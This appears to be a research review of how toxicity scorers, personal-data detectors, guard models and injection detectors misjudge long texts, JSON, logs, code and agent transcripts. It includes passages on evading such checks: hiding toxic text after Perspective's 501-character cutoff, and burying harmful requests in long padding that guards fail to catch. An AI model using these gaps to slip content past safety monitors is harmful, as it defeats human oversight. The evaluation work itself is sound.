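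Web pages and model outputs differ from Perspective's training data, which consisted of millions of comments from sources such as the forums of The New York Times, according to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023). Between 3 and 10 people rated each comment, and a comment that 6 out of 10 raters called toxic was labelled 0.6. But a score of 0.6 for a web page doesn't mean that six in ten readers would object to it. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, unlike any ordinary collection of documents.

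High scores are unreliable even on short comments, before any error due to length. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, had 17,280 people rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five raters per comment. The raters judged only about half of the comments that Perspective scored above 0.9 to be at least moderately toxic.

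Researchers have used a single toxicity score to decide what to do with a whole document. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) removed high-scoring pages from C4, a large collection of web text, before training language models on the rest. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the pages. In *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus*, Park and Rudzicz (2022) ranked a third of another web collection by score and trained models on the top and bottom few percent. Length can distort these two methods differently, because a filter depends on scores near its threshold, while a ranking depends on every document's score relative to the others.

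### Samples of 20 tokens

Evaluations of language models instead used samples that were too short. In the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark, a model continues each of 100,000 prompts 25 times, and Perspective scores the first 20 tokens of each continuation. A prompt counts as having produced toxic text if any of its 25 scores exceeds 0.5.

Welbl and colleagues found two faults in this procedure. Twenty tokens can be too little context to judge whether a text is toxic. A fixed limit can also cut a word short and leave a fragment such as "ass", which the classifier may score as toxic. They repeated the evaluation with longer samples and removed unfinished sentences from the end. The overall results were similar, but Perspective's scores tended to agree better with human raters on longer texts.

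This is consistent with the evidence on dilution, because the extra text here completed a fragment, while the padding in the guard-model experiments surrounded a complete harmful text with unrelated material. Splitting a document after a fixed number of characters can also cut words off and cause the same false alarms at the end of each chunk.

Because one flagged sample in 25 is enough to count, false alarms also accumulate across samples, as they do across chunks. When Welbl and colleagues' standard model wrote without a prompt, it had a 16% chance of producing at least one flagged sample in 25. If errors were independent, a false-positive rate of 0.7% per sample would give the same result for a model that never wrote anything toxic. Some of the flagged text was certainly toxic, but the 16% figure alone doesn't show how much.

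Human raters often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained after strong measures to reduce toxicity. This is expected from the base rates, because false alarms make up a larger share of flagged samples as toxic samples become rarer.

### Whether short comments score higher

Soon after Perspective's launch, users complained that it was more likely to rate short texts as toxic, according to Jiang and Vosoughi (2020), in *Not Judging a User by Their Cover*. They pass on the complaint without any measurements by length, but they do list scores for short, harmless sentences from August 2017:

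| Words after "I am a" | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| man | 0.20 |
| woman | 0.42 |
| gay man | 0.57 |
| black man | 0.80 |
| gay black woman | 0.87 |

All of these are short, yet the longer ones score higher because the added words name social groups, so brevity alone evidently did not produce a high score. More likely, a short text has few other words to dilute the effect of a suspicious one.

Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw reported the problem with identity terms in 2018. Jiang and Vosoughi repeat Jigsaw's explanation that most training comments with these terms were toxic, and too few harmless comments contained them. The model learned to treat the terms as a sign of toxicity, and it could have learned a similar shortcut from length.

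Some researchers avoid the problem by discarding text. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) excludes comments shorter than 15 characters or longer than 300, citing the known limitations of toxicity models on short and very long text. This probably makes the remaining scores more reliable, but it removes the comments that could show how length affects toxicity scores.

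### Ten documents scored three ways

The most direct comparison for longer text is small. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, wanted toxicity scores for the training data of a language model at Nvidia. They took ten documents of 2,168 to 9,917 characters and had Perspective score each one whole. They then split the documents into chunks of 2,000 or 5,000 characters and took a weighted average of the chunk scores. These are five of the ten:

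| Document | Characters | Whole document | 2,000-character chunks | 5,000-character chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,337 | 0.081 | 0.073 | 0.081 |
| 6 | 9,820 | 0.140 | 0.180 | 0.205 |
| 7 | 9,917 | 0.085 | 0.205 | 0.243 |
| 9 | 9,644 | 0.259 | 0.388 | 0.284 |
| 10 | 6,964 | 0.221 | 0.364 | 0.355 |

Perspective ranked the documents in mostly the same order whether it scored them whole, in short chunks or in long ones. Prabhumoye and colleagues stress the changes in the ranking. Document 7, for example, had the fifth-lowest score when scored whole, the seventh-lowest with short chunks and the eighth-lowest with long ones. But of the 45 pairs of documents, 40 kept their whole-document order with short chunks and 38 with long ones, and some of the reversals involve whole-document scores that differ by less than 0.006.

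Five of the documents fit into a single 5,000-character chunk, so their scores in the last column had to match the whole-document scores. For each of the other five, both chunked averages are higher than the whole-document score, so chunking did more than add noise.

No score in the full table exceeds 0.388, so the choice of method would not affect any decision at a threshold of 0.5. But at the stricter threshold of 0.2 that Welbl and colleagues used, a filter would remove three of the ten documents if it scored them whole, four if it scored them in short chunks, and five if it scored them in long chunks.

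Ten documents are enough to show that the method matters, but not how often or by how much in a large collection. Nobody rated these documents for toxicity, so the higher scores could be false alarms or the lower ones could be misses. Prabhumoye and colleagues conclude that averaging chunk scores gives inaccurate results, so they cut their training data into 2,000-token samples before scoring it and did not try to compute a score for each whole document.

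### The first 501 characters

Talas and Hutchings found a possible explanation while studying song lyrics on a cybercrime forum for *Hacker's Paradise* (2023). They investigated why Perspective was unreliable on the lyrics and found that it accepted requests of up to 20 kilobytes, about 20,000 characters of English, but processed only the first 501 characters. They reported this to Google as a bug and warned that users could hide toxic text behind harmless padding. Hartmann and colleagues note that the published documentation doesn't mention the 501-character limit.

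If the limit already applied when Prabhumoye and colleagues ran their comparison, each whole-document score covered only the document's opening. Splitting a document would then have meant scoring the opening of every chunk, which would explain the higher averages if the documents began more mildly than they continued.

The published scores allow a rough check. Under this explanation, the first 5,000-character chunk must get the same score as the whole document, because both begin with the same 501 characters. If the average is weighted by length, the score of the remaining chunk follows from simple arithmetic. For document 10 it would be 0.70:

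(6,964 × 0.3546 − 5,000 × 0.2208) / 1,964 ≈ 0.70

The same calculation gives 0.40 for document 7 and between 0.09 and 0.31 for the other three. These are all possible scores, so the table is consistent with the explanation, but it is also consistent with ordinary dilution across the whole text. If the first explanation is right, a moderator using a threshold of 0.5 would have passed document 10 as a whole but flagged its final part.

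The limit could have affected much larger studies. Prabhumoye and colleagues equate 20,000 characters with about 4,000 tokens, so each of their 2,000-token samples had around 10,000 characters, of which Perspective would have used only 5%. *Characterization of Political Polarized Users Attacked by Language Toxicity on Twitter* (2024) aggregated the replies each user received, then sent them to Perspective. If the replies formed a single text, the score covered only the first few.

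Cutting off a long document after 501 characters misses anything toxic that comes later, and it can overstate the toxicity of a document that opens with an insult and then moves on. Scoring each comment separately avoids most of this. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026) did so for 10,845 Reddit comments on technology-facilitated abuse, after removing web addresses, hashtags and emojis. It then recorded whether each discussion had any comments scoring above 0.5, and how many. Under the first measure, longer discussions are more likely to be flagged because of a false alarm, so a count or share of flagged comments is safer for comparing discussions of different lengths.

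### Code and technical discussion

Perspective rarely gave high scores to technical text, even though such text contains many words that sound violent, such as "kill" and "abort". Prabhumoye and colleagues scored samples from fifteen datasets and reported the share that scored at least 0.5. That share was 18% for a collection of books, 11% for a collection of stories, and below 1% for code from GitHub, questions and answers from Stack Exchange, and scientific papers from arXiv.

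These shares also put an upper bound on the false-positive rate. If nearly all of the GitHub samples were harmless, Perspective can't have wrongly flagged much more than 1% of them. That is somewhat reassuring about score inflation in code at that threshold, although 1% is still a lot if truly toxic code comments are rarer than that. The shares don't measure recall, which would require human labels.

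The 501-character limit makes even this result less reassuring. Source files often begin with a copyright notice and a list of imported libraries, so Perspective may never have scored the part where a programmer writes comments. A test on the body of the files could give a different result.

Kumar and colleagues' findings on ordinary comments suggest that technical text could receive toxicity scores that are too high or too low. In the 100 comments where Perspective's score most exceeded the human ratings, 82% contained profanity that the raters did not consider toxic. One harmless compliment that began with a swear word scored 0.83. Perspective could wrongly flag programmers who swear about a bug for the same reason.

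In another example, a comment with a swear word joined to its neighbours scored 0.21, but adding spaces between the words raised the score to 0.93. Programmers routinely join words in variable and function names. An offensive variable name might therefore go undetected, and a harmless name that contains "kill" might not raise the score as much as the same word in a sentence.

None of these studies measured toxicity scores on agent transcripts. The GitHub result is the closest, but a code repository lacks a transcript's mixture of user messages, tool outputs and repeated templates, so the result doesn't show whether that mixture would raise or lower the scores.

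### Perspective's replacements

Perspective is about to close, and Jigsaw is not offering support for moving to another service. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can still compare new classifiers with it after it closes. They cannot use these scores to test Perspective on a new document or to compare whole and chunked versions of an old one.

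The most used open alternative, Detoxify, was trained on comments Jigsaw released for three public competitions, so it uses Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic regardless of tone. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) found that, on tweets, Perspective's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with Detoxify's and 0.72 with those of OpenAI's moderation service. Agreement on tweets is a poor guide to agreement on documents, because most tweets are short enough for Perspective to process in full.

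OpenAI's service is free and scores text in thirteen categories, including harassment, violence and self-harm. Its current guide gives a limit of 20 megabytes for images but no limit for text and no advice on chunking. Mistral and Meta publish limits of 128,000 and 512 tokens, respectively, for their classifiers. When developers request scores along with a model's answer, OpenAI's main interface returns one result for the input and one for the output. The guide doesn't explain how the service arrives at a single result for a long input.

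OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (June 2026) doesn't discuss long inputs, chunking or recalibration. Its evaluations date from September 2024. Besides OpenAI's own test set, the comparison data consists of tweets, forum posts, and comments from Reddit and Jigsaw. The document reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. Scores range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. The document doesn't break these scores down by length or report false-positive rates.

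In *Moderation raises 429 rate limit error for long input*, an April 2024 discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, one participant recalled that earlier documentation had described the service as splitting text into chunks and reporting the highest score. If the current model works this way, false alarms should become more common as inputs get longer. But this recollection is about an older model, and OpenAI's current documentation neither confirms nor rules it out.

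The same discussion shows how improvised fixes can push errors in opposite directions. A developer found that the service rejected one text at 6,000 characters but accepted it at 5,999. The failures were concentrated in a few languages, and Korean made up 0.5% of the developer's dataset but 66% of the errors. Another participant submitted 2.5 million tokens and received no error. The developer split rejected texts in half, repeatedly if necessary, and kept the highest score in each category, which lets false alarms accumulate. A collaborator had instead cut off the last tenth of a text after each error, which misses anything harmful at the end.

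For agents, according to OpenAI's guide, the scores cover tool-call arguments and tool outputs that appear in the conversation, but not the names, descriptions or schemas of tools (a schema is a formal list of the fields a tool accepts). This keeps some boilerplate away from the classifier, but the field names inside a JSON output would still be scored. The guide also warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content, and advises developers not to treat the scores as automatic decisions to block.

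The guide addresses recalibration for changes to the model, not for text length. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model, so rules that depend on particular scores may need adjusting. Such upgrades can change scores substantially. Hartmann and colleagues describe a later version of Perspective that moved about 10,000 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 the other way, cutting the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on another benchmark. A developer who compares short texts scored before an upgrade with long texts scored after it could easily mistake the effect of the upgrade for an effect of length.

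## Personal-data detectors on logs, JSON and code

Personal-data detectors mark individual strings rather than giving a whole text one score, as toxicity scorers do. Logs, JSON records and source code are full of strings that resemble phone numbers, dates of birth or passwords, which a detector can mark by mistake. *The Tragedy of Convenience* (Danish, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to look for personal data behind links sent by text message. Reviewers confirmed 29% of the model's flags on page text but only 8% of those on JSON. How the study selected its JSON may explain much of that gap, but the model probably did raise more false alarms on JSON.

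### Why identifiers resemble personal data

Pattern matchers identify personal data by the shape of a string. The passport pattern in *mOSCAR* (2024), a collection of web documents, accepts any string of 6 to 15 capital letters and digits. If applied to individual log values, it would match the word `WARNING` and the date `20261103`. The card-number pattern is stricter but would still match about 17% of random 16-digit identifiers. Real card numbers end in a check digit, which would be correct in only one in ten random numbers, so testing it would lower the rate to about 1.7%.

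A detector can mistake a Unix timestamp, which counts the seconds since 1970, for a US phone number because both have ten digits. Book numbers cause similar confusion, so *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) discards any phone match within 50 characters of "ISBN", "DOI" or a hash sign. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) describes further rules that reject matches if they are followed by another digit, appear near a mention of part numbers, or have an invalid area code. The area-code rule also removes Unix timestamps, which will begin with 1 until 2033, because US area codes never begin with 0 or 1. It can't remove a ten-digit order number that begins with a valid area code, such as San Francisco's 415.

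Named-entity recognisers rely on capital letters and neighbouring words, which records often lack. A recogniser will usually find the name in "Medical records for John Smith" but miss it in the web address `/records/john-smith/summary` (examples from Stantchev's *Hardening x402*, 2026).

A language model can use more of the context to work out what a number is and whom it belongs to, but it also depends on the labels it learned from. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) relabelled AI4Privacy, a synthetic dataset, under a rule that an ambiguous number needs supporting context. In five categories, including passport and Social Security numbers, between 59% and 86% of the positive examples were positive only under the original labels. For example, one sentence tells someone to bring their "YV9022888", which the dataset labels a passport number although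 the sentence doesn't mention a passport. Two other language models checked a sample of the removed labels and agreed with only about 70% of the removals, so the true share of unsupported labels is probably lower. Even so, a model trained on the original labels may learn to flag any string with the right format, and a log contains thousands of such strings.

### False matches add up

If a detector wrongly matches a fixed share of harmless candidate strings, the expected number of false matches is proportional to the number of candidates. This table assumes one false match per 5,000 candidates. It also assumes that errors are independent, as the formula for chunks does.

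| Candidate strings in a harmless document | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 20,000 | 4 | 98% |

A detector's precision per match may be the same at every length. Suppose that 90% of its matches in a company's files are genuine, in short and long files alike. The genuine matches may be concentrated in a few customer files, while the false ones turn up wherever there are identifiers. If the company labels every file with a match as containing personal data, it will mislabel nearly all of the long logs that contain no personal data.

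Counting flagged threads instead of flagged text fields can raise the rate tenfold. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) ran Presidio, an open-source detector originally from Microsoft that combines patterns with a named-entity recogniser, on posts and comments from a social network for AI agents. It flagged 12,435 of 2.66 million text fields, or 0.47%. A thread has about 11 fields on average, so up to 5.3% of threads contained a flagged field. Brach and colleagues do not report how many flags were correct, so these figures are only upper limits on the false-alarm rates. They also left person names out of the search, and including them would probably have added many more flags.

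False matches often cluster in a few files. For *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) searched a large collection of source code for email addresses, IP addresses and secret keys. Among Python files with at least one match, the median was one, but about one file in a thousand had 135 or more. In some of the files with many matches, the detector had split long encoded strings into several "keys". When false matches cluster, fewer files get a false label than the table predicts, but redaction can ruin the files that do.

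Misses also add up when the aim is to remove all personal data from a document. *LeakageBench* (2026), a test of redaction on 500 page images, has about 24 marked items per page. If a detector finds 99% of items and its errors are independent, it would miss at least one item on 21% of such pages, and a single missed item can make a page unsafe to release.

It is easier to detect whether a document contains a given type of data at all. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, tested four detectors on 1,773 annotated pages from old business records. Presidio found 97% of the documents with a Social Security number, Google's service 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft's Azure service 70%. These figures don't measure false alarms, which would be a serious problem for addresses. None of the detectors separates home addresses from business addresses, so an address detector would flag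 practically every letterhead. Larson and Leach annotated the pages by hand instead. They counted home addresses but not business addresses as sensitive, and found sensitive data of any kind in 4% of the collection's 400,000 pages.

### Page text and JSON behind SMS links

Danish and colleagues collected links from public websites that display text messages sent to shared phone numbers. They opened each link, extracted the visible text from a screenshot, and saved any JSON the page loaded. They then used the language model gpt-oss-120b to search the text and JSON for 66 types of personal data, and two reviewers checked everything it flagged.

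| | Page text | JSON payloads |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs searched | 87,080 | 14,104 |
| Inputs flagged | 1,916 (2.2%) | 1,958 (13.9%) |
| Flags confirmed | 553 (29%) | 148 (8%) |
| False flags as a share of inputs without confirmed personal data | 1.6% | 13.0% |

The difference between the two confirmation rates doesn't isolate the effect of format, because Danish and colleagues searched the page text first and then excluded 440 payloads whose pages they had already found to contain personal data. This removed many of the easiest correct flags. If the model had flagged all 440 and the reviewers had confirmed every one, the rate for JSON would have been 588 of 2,398, or 25%, close to the 29% for page text.

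The false-positive rates in the last row are more useful, because removing payloads with genuine personal data hardly affects them. The rate on JSON is about eight times the rate on page text. But the pages differed as well as the format. Telegram and Viber accounted for 78% of the pages, mostly for verifying login codes, and such pages probably contain little that a detector could mistake for personal data. If none of the false flags came from them, the rate on the remaining pages would be about 7%, still only a little over half the rate on JSON.

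Most of the false flags on JSON were for public information, such as a company's contact details, which the prompt had told the model to ignore. The model had often correctly recognised an email address or phone number but misjudged whose it was. On a web page, an address's position in the footer may make this clear, but in JSON the evidence has to come from nearby field names. The reviewers also had trouble telling whose data it was, and they confirmed a personal-looking address only if other fields linked it to the user, so some of the flags they rejected may have been correct.

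Danish and colleagues do not break down the errors by length. Length may account for part of the difference, because JSON payloads can be long and each company address in one is another chance for a false positive.

### Scanner reports and payment records

Software version numbers often cause false matches in technical records. In *AnonShield*, Kapelinski, Lautert and colleagues (2026) tested ways to remove sensitive information from vulnerability scanner reports. Three specialists annotated 67 records, marking both personal data and technical identifiers such as hostnames. One configuration ran all of Presidio's recognisers, and another ran only those relevant to security reports.

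| Recognisers | Correct matches | False matches | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 724 | 287 | 25 | 71.6% | 96.7% |
| Relevant ones only | 724 | 64 | 25 | 91.9% | 96.7% |

Many of the false matches were version numbers, such as 2.4.51, that Presidio's recognisers mislabelled as dates or IP addresses. Dropping the irrelevant recognisers removed 78% of the false matches without losing any correct matches. The 67 records came from a set of 6,472, which at the same rates would produce about 28,000 false matches with all the recognisers and 6,200 with the smaller selection.

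The remaining misses were also partly due to format. Nineteen of the 25 were organisation names in formulaic lines that gave the recogniser too little context. Templates can cause false positives just as regularly. An earlier version of the tool labelled the "Medium" in "Severity: Medium" as an organisation. Kapelinski and colleagues solved this with rules that tell the software to always or never replace the value of a given field. Such rules work only for formats that the operator knows in advance.

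Stantchev tested Presidio on 2,000 synthetic payment records of the kind that AI agents send when they buy access to a web service. Each record has a web address, a description and a reason for the payment. Presidio wrongly marked 21 strings as person names, including generic nouns and service names, so its precision on names was 0.894. The format of these records caused far more misses than false alarms. Recall on names was only 0.551, largely because Presidio missed abbreviated names and names in web addresses.

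Presidio made no errors on email addresses, card numbers, bank account numbers or Social Security numbers. But a program generated the records from templates, and they probably contained few look-alikes such as 16-digit order numbers, so real payment data could well produce false matches.

Raising the confidence threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 had almost no effect on the results. Presidio's pattern recognisers gave their matches a fixed score of 0.85, so any threshold below that accepts all of them. To reduce false matches of this kind, an operator has to change the patterns or remove them as Kapelinski and colleagues did.

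### Secret keys in source code

Secret keys are hard to distinguish from other random-looking text. Ben Allal and colleagues used a tool that searches for known key formats and for high-entropy strings, whose characters look random. Hashes and randomly generated identifiers look random too, and the tool sometimes flagged file paths and web addresses. To reduce these errors, the team added a filter for readable text and another for words such as "sha" or "md5" near the match. When detecting IP addresses, they ignored strings of four single digits, which were mostly version numbers, unless "dns" or "server" appeared within 100 characters.

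With these filters, precision on keys was almost 80% and recall slightly above 50%. Looser settings found more keys but raised more false alarms. Both figures are rough because the test set of 400 files had only 34 keys. Ben Allal and colleagues had picked files that similar tools marked as likely to contain personal data or secrets. Precision would probably be lower in ordinary files, where keys are rarer. Recall may be lower too, since files in which such tools miss every key were less likely to be included in the test.

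*Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the filter on CredData, a collection of code files with real credentials and look-alikes. The filter found 96.5% of the tokens that belonged to secrets, but a quarter of the tokens it flagged were not part of a secret. The model card lists hashes, placeholders and sample credentials among the harmless strings the filter may redact.

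### Nearby clues and long inputs

Privacy Filter has a 128,000-token window, but it judges each string by a much smaller stretch of text. In each of its eight layers, a token can draw on only the 128 tokens on either side, so information can travel at most 1,024 tokens in either direction. Padding beyond that distance should not dilute the evidence for a phone number, whereas padding does dilute the evidence for harmful text in a guard model. The number of false matches should still grow roughly in proportion to input length. De Bourcy and colleagues report no test of either prediction.

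In a test of how much the model depends on nearby clues, it found 92% of private phone numbers in short synthetic sentences when a description such as "my home number is" came first, 57% when the description came afterwards, and 32% when there was none. This suggests that JSON suits the model fairly well, because each field name comes immediately before its value. In a long table, the column headings appear only once, at the top, and can no longer influence the result after about 1,000 tokens.

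The model depends much less on clues for some categories. Without a clue, it still found 80% to 96% of account numbers, web addresses, people's names and email addresses. It may therefore flag order numbers and file numbers that look like account numbers, as it did with the project file number in OpenAI's sample email.

In another experiment, an early sentence gave a code word for an account number or national identity number, and the number appeared later beside the code word. Recall fell as the distance between the sentence and the number grew. De Bourcy and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few such cases, but beyond 1,024 tokens the model's design prevents it from connecting the two. This experiment is close to a controlled test of length, but it measures the effect of distance to a clue and covers only missed detections.

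Line breaks and dates are more likely to cause false alarms. Precision fell to 45% on texts in which line breaks split up the personal data, partly because the model mistook fragments of web addresses for people's names. Software that wraps long lines, as AgentDojo does when it writes YAML, could cause the same error. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) attributes 44.5% of Privacy Filter's false positives to dates in a test of 100 synthetic samples. Logs might trigger many such false positives because nearly every line has a timestamp, but the samples were not logs, and the model is supposed to mark only dates that identify a person.

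Detectors that must list all the personal data in a text at once seem to miss more of it as the text grows. *Redact or Keep?* (2026) describes a test of Gemma E4B, a small language model, on 156 educational dialogues. Average recall was 0.54 for dialogues under 2,000 characters and 0.11 for those of 20,000 or more. The dialogues differed in content as well as length, and a linear fit on length explains only 12% of the variation in recall. Attention may spread too thinly over a long dialogue, but the model also had to write a longer list of answers, which could itself cause misses.

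### Few tests on logs and agent records

Most recent comparisons of personal-data detectors use text other than logs, JSON and code. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) covers 32 datasets of general personal data, financial documents, customer support, medical and legal text, and ordinary named entities, but has no category for logs or agent transcripts. *SDLog* (2025) tests a trained detector on software logs from sources left out of training. It also reports that researchers and practitioners have no agreed set of patterns for sensitive data in logs. Two teams can therefore search the same log and count different strings as personal data.

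Hsu and Berlin trained their own detector on data that included agent transcripts, but tested it on two synthetic datasets. They compared it with Privacy Filter and two GLiNER-type models, which are named-entity recognisers that take a list of category names along with the text. For each detector and category, they set the threshold so that at most 0.1% of 100,000 chatbot conversations were wrongly flagged. Their model found 92% of Social Security numbers in AI4Privacy under the new labels, and Nvidia's GLiNER model found 49%.

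The 0.1% limit applies to each category separately, so with twelve categories, up to 1.2% of conversations could receive at least one false flag. The rate on logs could be much higher, because a log contains far more identifiers than a typical conversation. Hsu and Berlin advise rechecking the thresholds on other kinds of traffic.

Their results also show that scores on technical text depend heavily on what counts as a correct match. When they began counting IP addresses inside web addresses as personal data, the Nvidia model's recall on IP addresses fell from 99.5% to 72.1%, although its output had not changed. One of their examples is 192.168.1.100, an address that works only inside a local network. Ben Allal and colleagues left such addresses in their code because they did not consider them sensitive, so a match that counts as correct in the first study would be a false alarm in theirs.

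Developers already run personal-data detection on agent records. *TrajLong* (2026) describes a pipeline that replaces names, phone numbers, card numbers and IP addresses in tool outputs and tool-call arguments before the transcripts become training data. A false match changes what the agent appears to have read or done. For example, if the pipeline mistook a version number for an IP address and replaced it, a later command that depends on that version might no longer make sense.

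## What lengths and formats the benchmarks contain

Logs and agent records are rare in tests of other safety classifiers too. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* ranks guard models and moderation services by their average F1 on three public test sets, WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest, which together hold 7,232 prompts. The mean prompt has about 38 words, based on the average lengths Chen and colleagues list for each set. XSTest prompts average eight words, yet they count for a third of the final score. Benchmarks made for agents contain longer records, but still far shorter ones than the longest real sessions.

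### Ten test sets

The table covers those three sets and seven others. Shire and Kim (2026) compiled one of them for *PIDS-Bench* to test injection detectors. Qwen3GuardTest and ReasoningShieldTest contain answers from reasoning models. Chen and colleagues give average but not maximum word counts.

| Test set | Average length | Maximum length | Safe share | Written by | Tool outputs | Results split by |
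|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 8 words | Unknown | 56% | People | No | Dataset |
| ToxicChat | 28 words | Unknown | 93% | People | No | Dataset |
| Aegis 2.0 (prompts) | 45 words | Over 1,000 tokens | 46% | Unknown | No | Length, in Ronchetti's audit |
| WildGuardTest (prompts) | 75 words | Unknown | 56% | People and models | No | Dataset |
| OpenAI Moderation | 111 words | Unknown | 69% | Unknown | No | Unknown |
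| Qwen3GuardTest (answers) | 681 words | Unknown | 46% | Models | No | Unknown |
| ReasoningShieldTest (answers) | 810 words | Unknown | 56% | Models | No | Unknown |
| POLY-GUARD | Unknown | Unknown | About half | Models | No | Domain |
| PIDS-Bench (main test) | Unknown | Unknown | 47% | People and models | Imitations, in a separate set | Type of stress |
| BIPIA | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Emails, tables and code with planted attacks | Unknown |

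Aegis 2.0 prompts average 45 words, but some exceed 1,000 tokens. Ronchetti found that a nearest-neighbour guard did much worse on these long prompts. If they are rare, a classifier could fail on all of them and its overall score would barely change.

Artificial Analysis scored only the prompts and left the assistant's answer empty. In WildGuardTest, the answers average 272 words, almost four times as long as the prompts, so this excluded most of the text. Artificial Analysis took prompt length into account when it selected a sample for its speed test, so it could break down accuracy by length without collecting new data. It also calls for future benchmarks to score guards on tool calls and multi-turn conversations.

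POLY-GUARD has more than 100,000 examples but a narrow range of formats, since all of them are statements, questions, instructions or conversations. Kang and colleagues had language models write text that breaks a specific rule, then write a harmless counterpart on the same topic. These counterparts are a good test of whether a guard reacts to the topic alone, but they are not records or logs. The guards were more reliable on conversations than on single requests, so more text does not always make the task harder. The conversations revealed the user's intent gradually, and the extra turns may have supplied useful evidence.

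### JSON and padding in PIDS-Bench

PIDS-Bench comes closest to testing the effects of boilerplate. One of its sets starts with 333 harmless prompts and 333 injections. Shire and Kim changed each one in three ways: they wrapped it in JSON, surrounded it with other text, or put a passage resembling a system prompt in front of it. The harmless prompts came from a larger set of 1,472 that are about security or AI systems but contain no attack. The table compares false-positive rates on the larger set with those on the altered harmless prompts. Shire and Kim trained the first three detectors themselves.

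| Detector | FPR, 1,472 harmless prompts | FPR, altered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 38.3% | 81.1% |
| DistilBERT | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Word and word-pair frequencies | 40.9% | 79.2% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 21.6% | 45.3% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 80.4% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 15.2% | 33.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 18.0% | 22.2% |

All seven detectors flagged a larger share of the altered prompts, which suggests score inflation. But the 333 prompts may have been harder than the rest before they were altered, so the first column is not an exact baseline.

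The altered-prompt rates also combine all three changes, and a fake system prompt is arguably more suspicious than a JSON wrapper. But DeBERTa-PI flagged 100% of the altered prompts, which includes every harmless prompt in JSON and every padded one. Shire and Kim's own DeBERTa averaged 81.1%, so it must have flagged at least 43% of the prompts under each change, even if it flagged all of them under the other two.

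The training data may have contributed to this. About 10% of the injections in PIDS-Bench's main collection sit inside tool-call parameters or API responses, whereas most of the harmless examples come from collections of ordinary instructions and questions. A detector trained on this data could learn to treat the format as suspicious. Shire and Kim found that words such as "tool", "system" and "disregard" raised the scores of their word-frequency detector. They suspect that their two neural detectors rely on similar surface features but have not tested this.

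The problem barely shows in the main test, which uses text like the training data. On that test, the DeBERTa model had an F1 of 98.8% and a false positive rate of 1.2%.

### Long attacks without long harmless text

A test that contains long attacks but no long harmless inputs cannot reveal score inflation. Chen and colleagues used two such sets. One has 320 prompts, averaging 26,278 words, that bury a harmful request under many example dialogues. The other has 960 prompts, averaging 4,558 words, that hide a harmful request in long text. Because every input in both sets is unsafe, a program that flagged anything over 1,000 words would score extremely well. Amazon's guardrail, which flagged every harmless input in General Analysis' long test, could also score very well on sets like these.

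Chen and colleagues used two other sets that are better balanced, longer versions of Qwen3GuardTest and ReasoningShieldTest. Each has an average length of about 6,300 words and a maximum of 16,381. They contain 490 and 1,238 safe answers respectively, which is enough to measure false alarms on long answers, but not on machine records.

Test sets of short inputs have the opposite gap. They lack long harmful inputs, so they can't show that a guard such as WildGuard catches 86% of unsafe samples at 256 words but almost none at 32,768.

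### How long agent benchmarks are

Guards for agents usually have to judge trajectories, which are complete records of a user's request and the agent's actions, tool calls and tool outputs. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares its benchmark of trajectories with earlier ones. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a guard that can judge either a finished trajectory or a single action before the agent takes it. It uses ATBench, R-Judge and ASSE-Security for finished trajectories. For single actions, it uses two sets derived from AgentDojo and from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks.

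| Benchmark | Unit judged | Cases | Average turns | Average tokens | Safe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Trajectory | 564 | 5.3 | 470 | Unknown |
| ASSE-Safety | Trajectory | 1,476 | 5.0 | 470 | Unknown |
| ASSE-Security | Trajectory | 817 | 5.8 | 780 | Unknown |
| ATBench, earlier release | Trajectory | 500 | 9.0 | 1,520 | Unknown |
| ATBench | Trajectory | 1,000 | 9.0 | 3,950 | 50.3% |
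| TS-Bench-Dojo | Action | 1,220 | Unknown | Unknown | At least 71% |
| TS-Bench-Harm | Action | 416 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The longest of these averages, ATBench's, is about 4,000 tokens per trajectory, the same length as the single code file that Veličković and colleagues gave to Gemma 2B. The agent transcripts on which Reflection AI trained its probes had a median of 18,600 tokens, nearly five times as many, and the longest real coding session in its test had 1.02 million, about 260 times as many. Neither figure gives the typical length of a real session, so we can't say how far ATBench falls short of ordinary use, but an agent that opens a few source files will exceed ATBench's average length.

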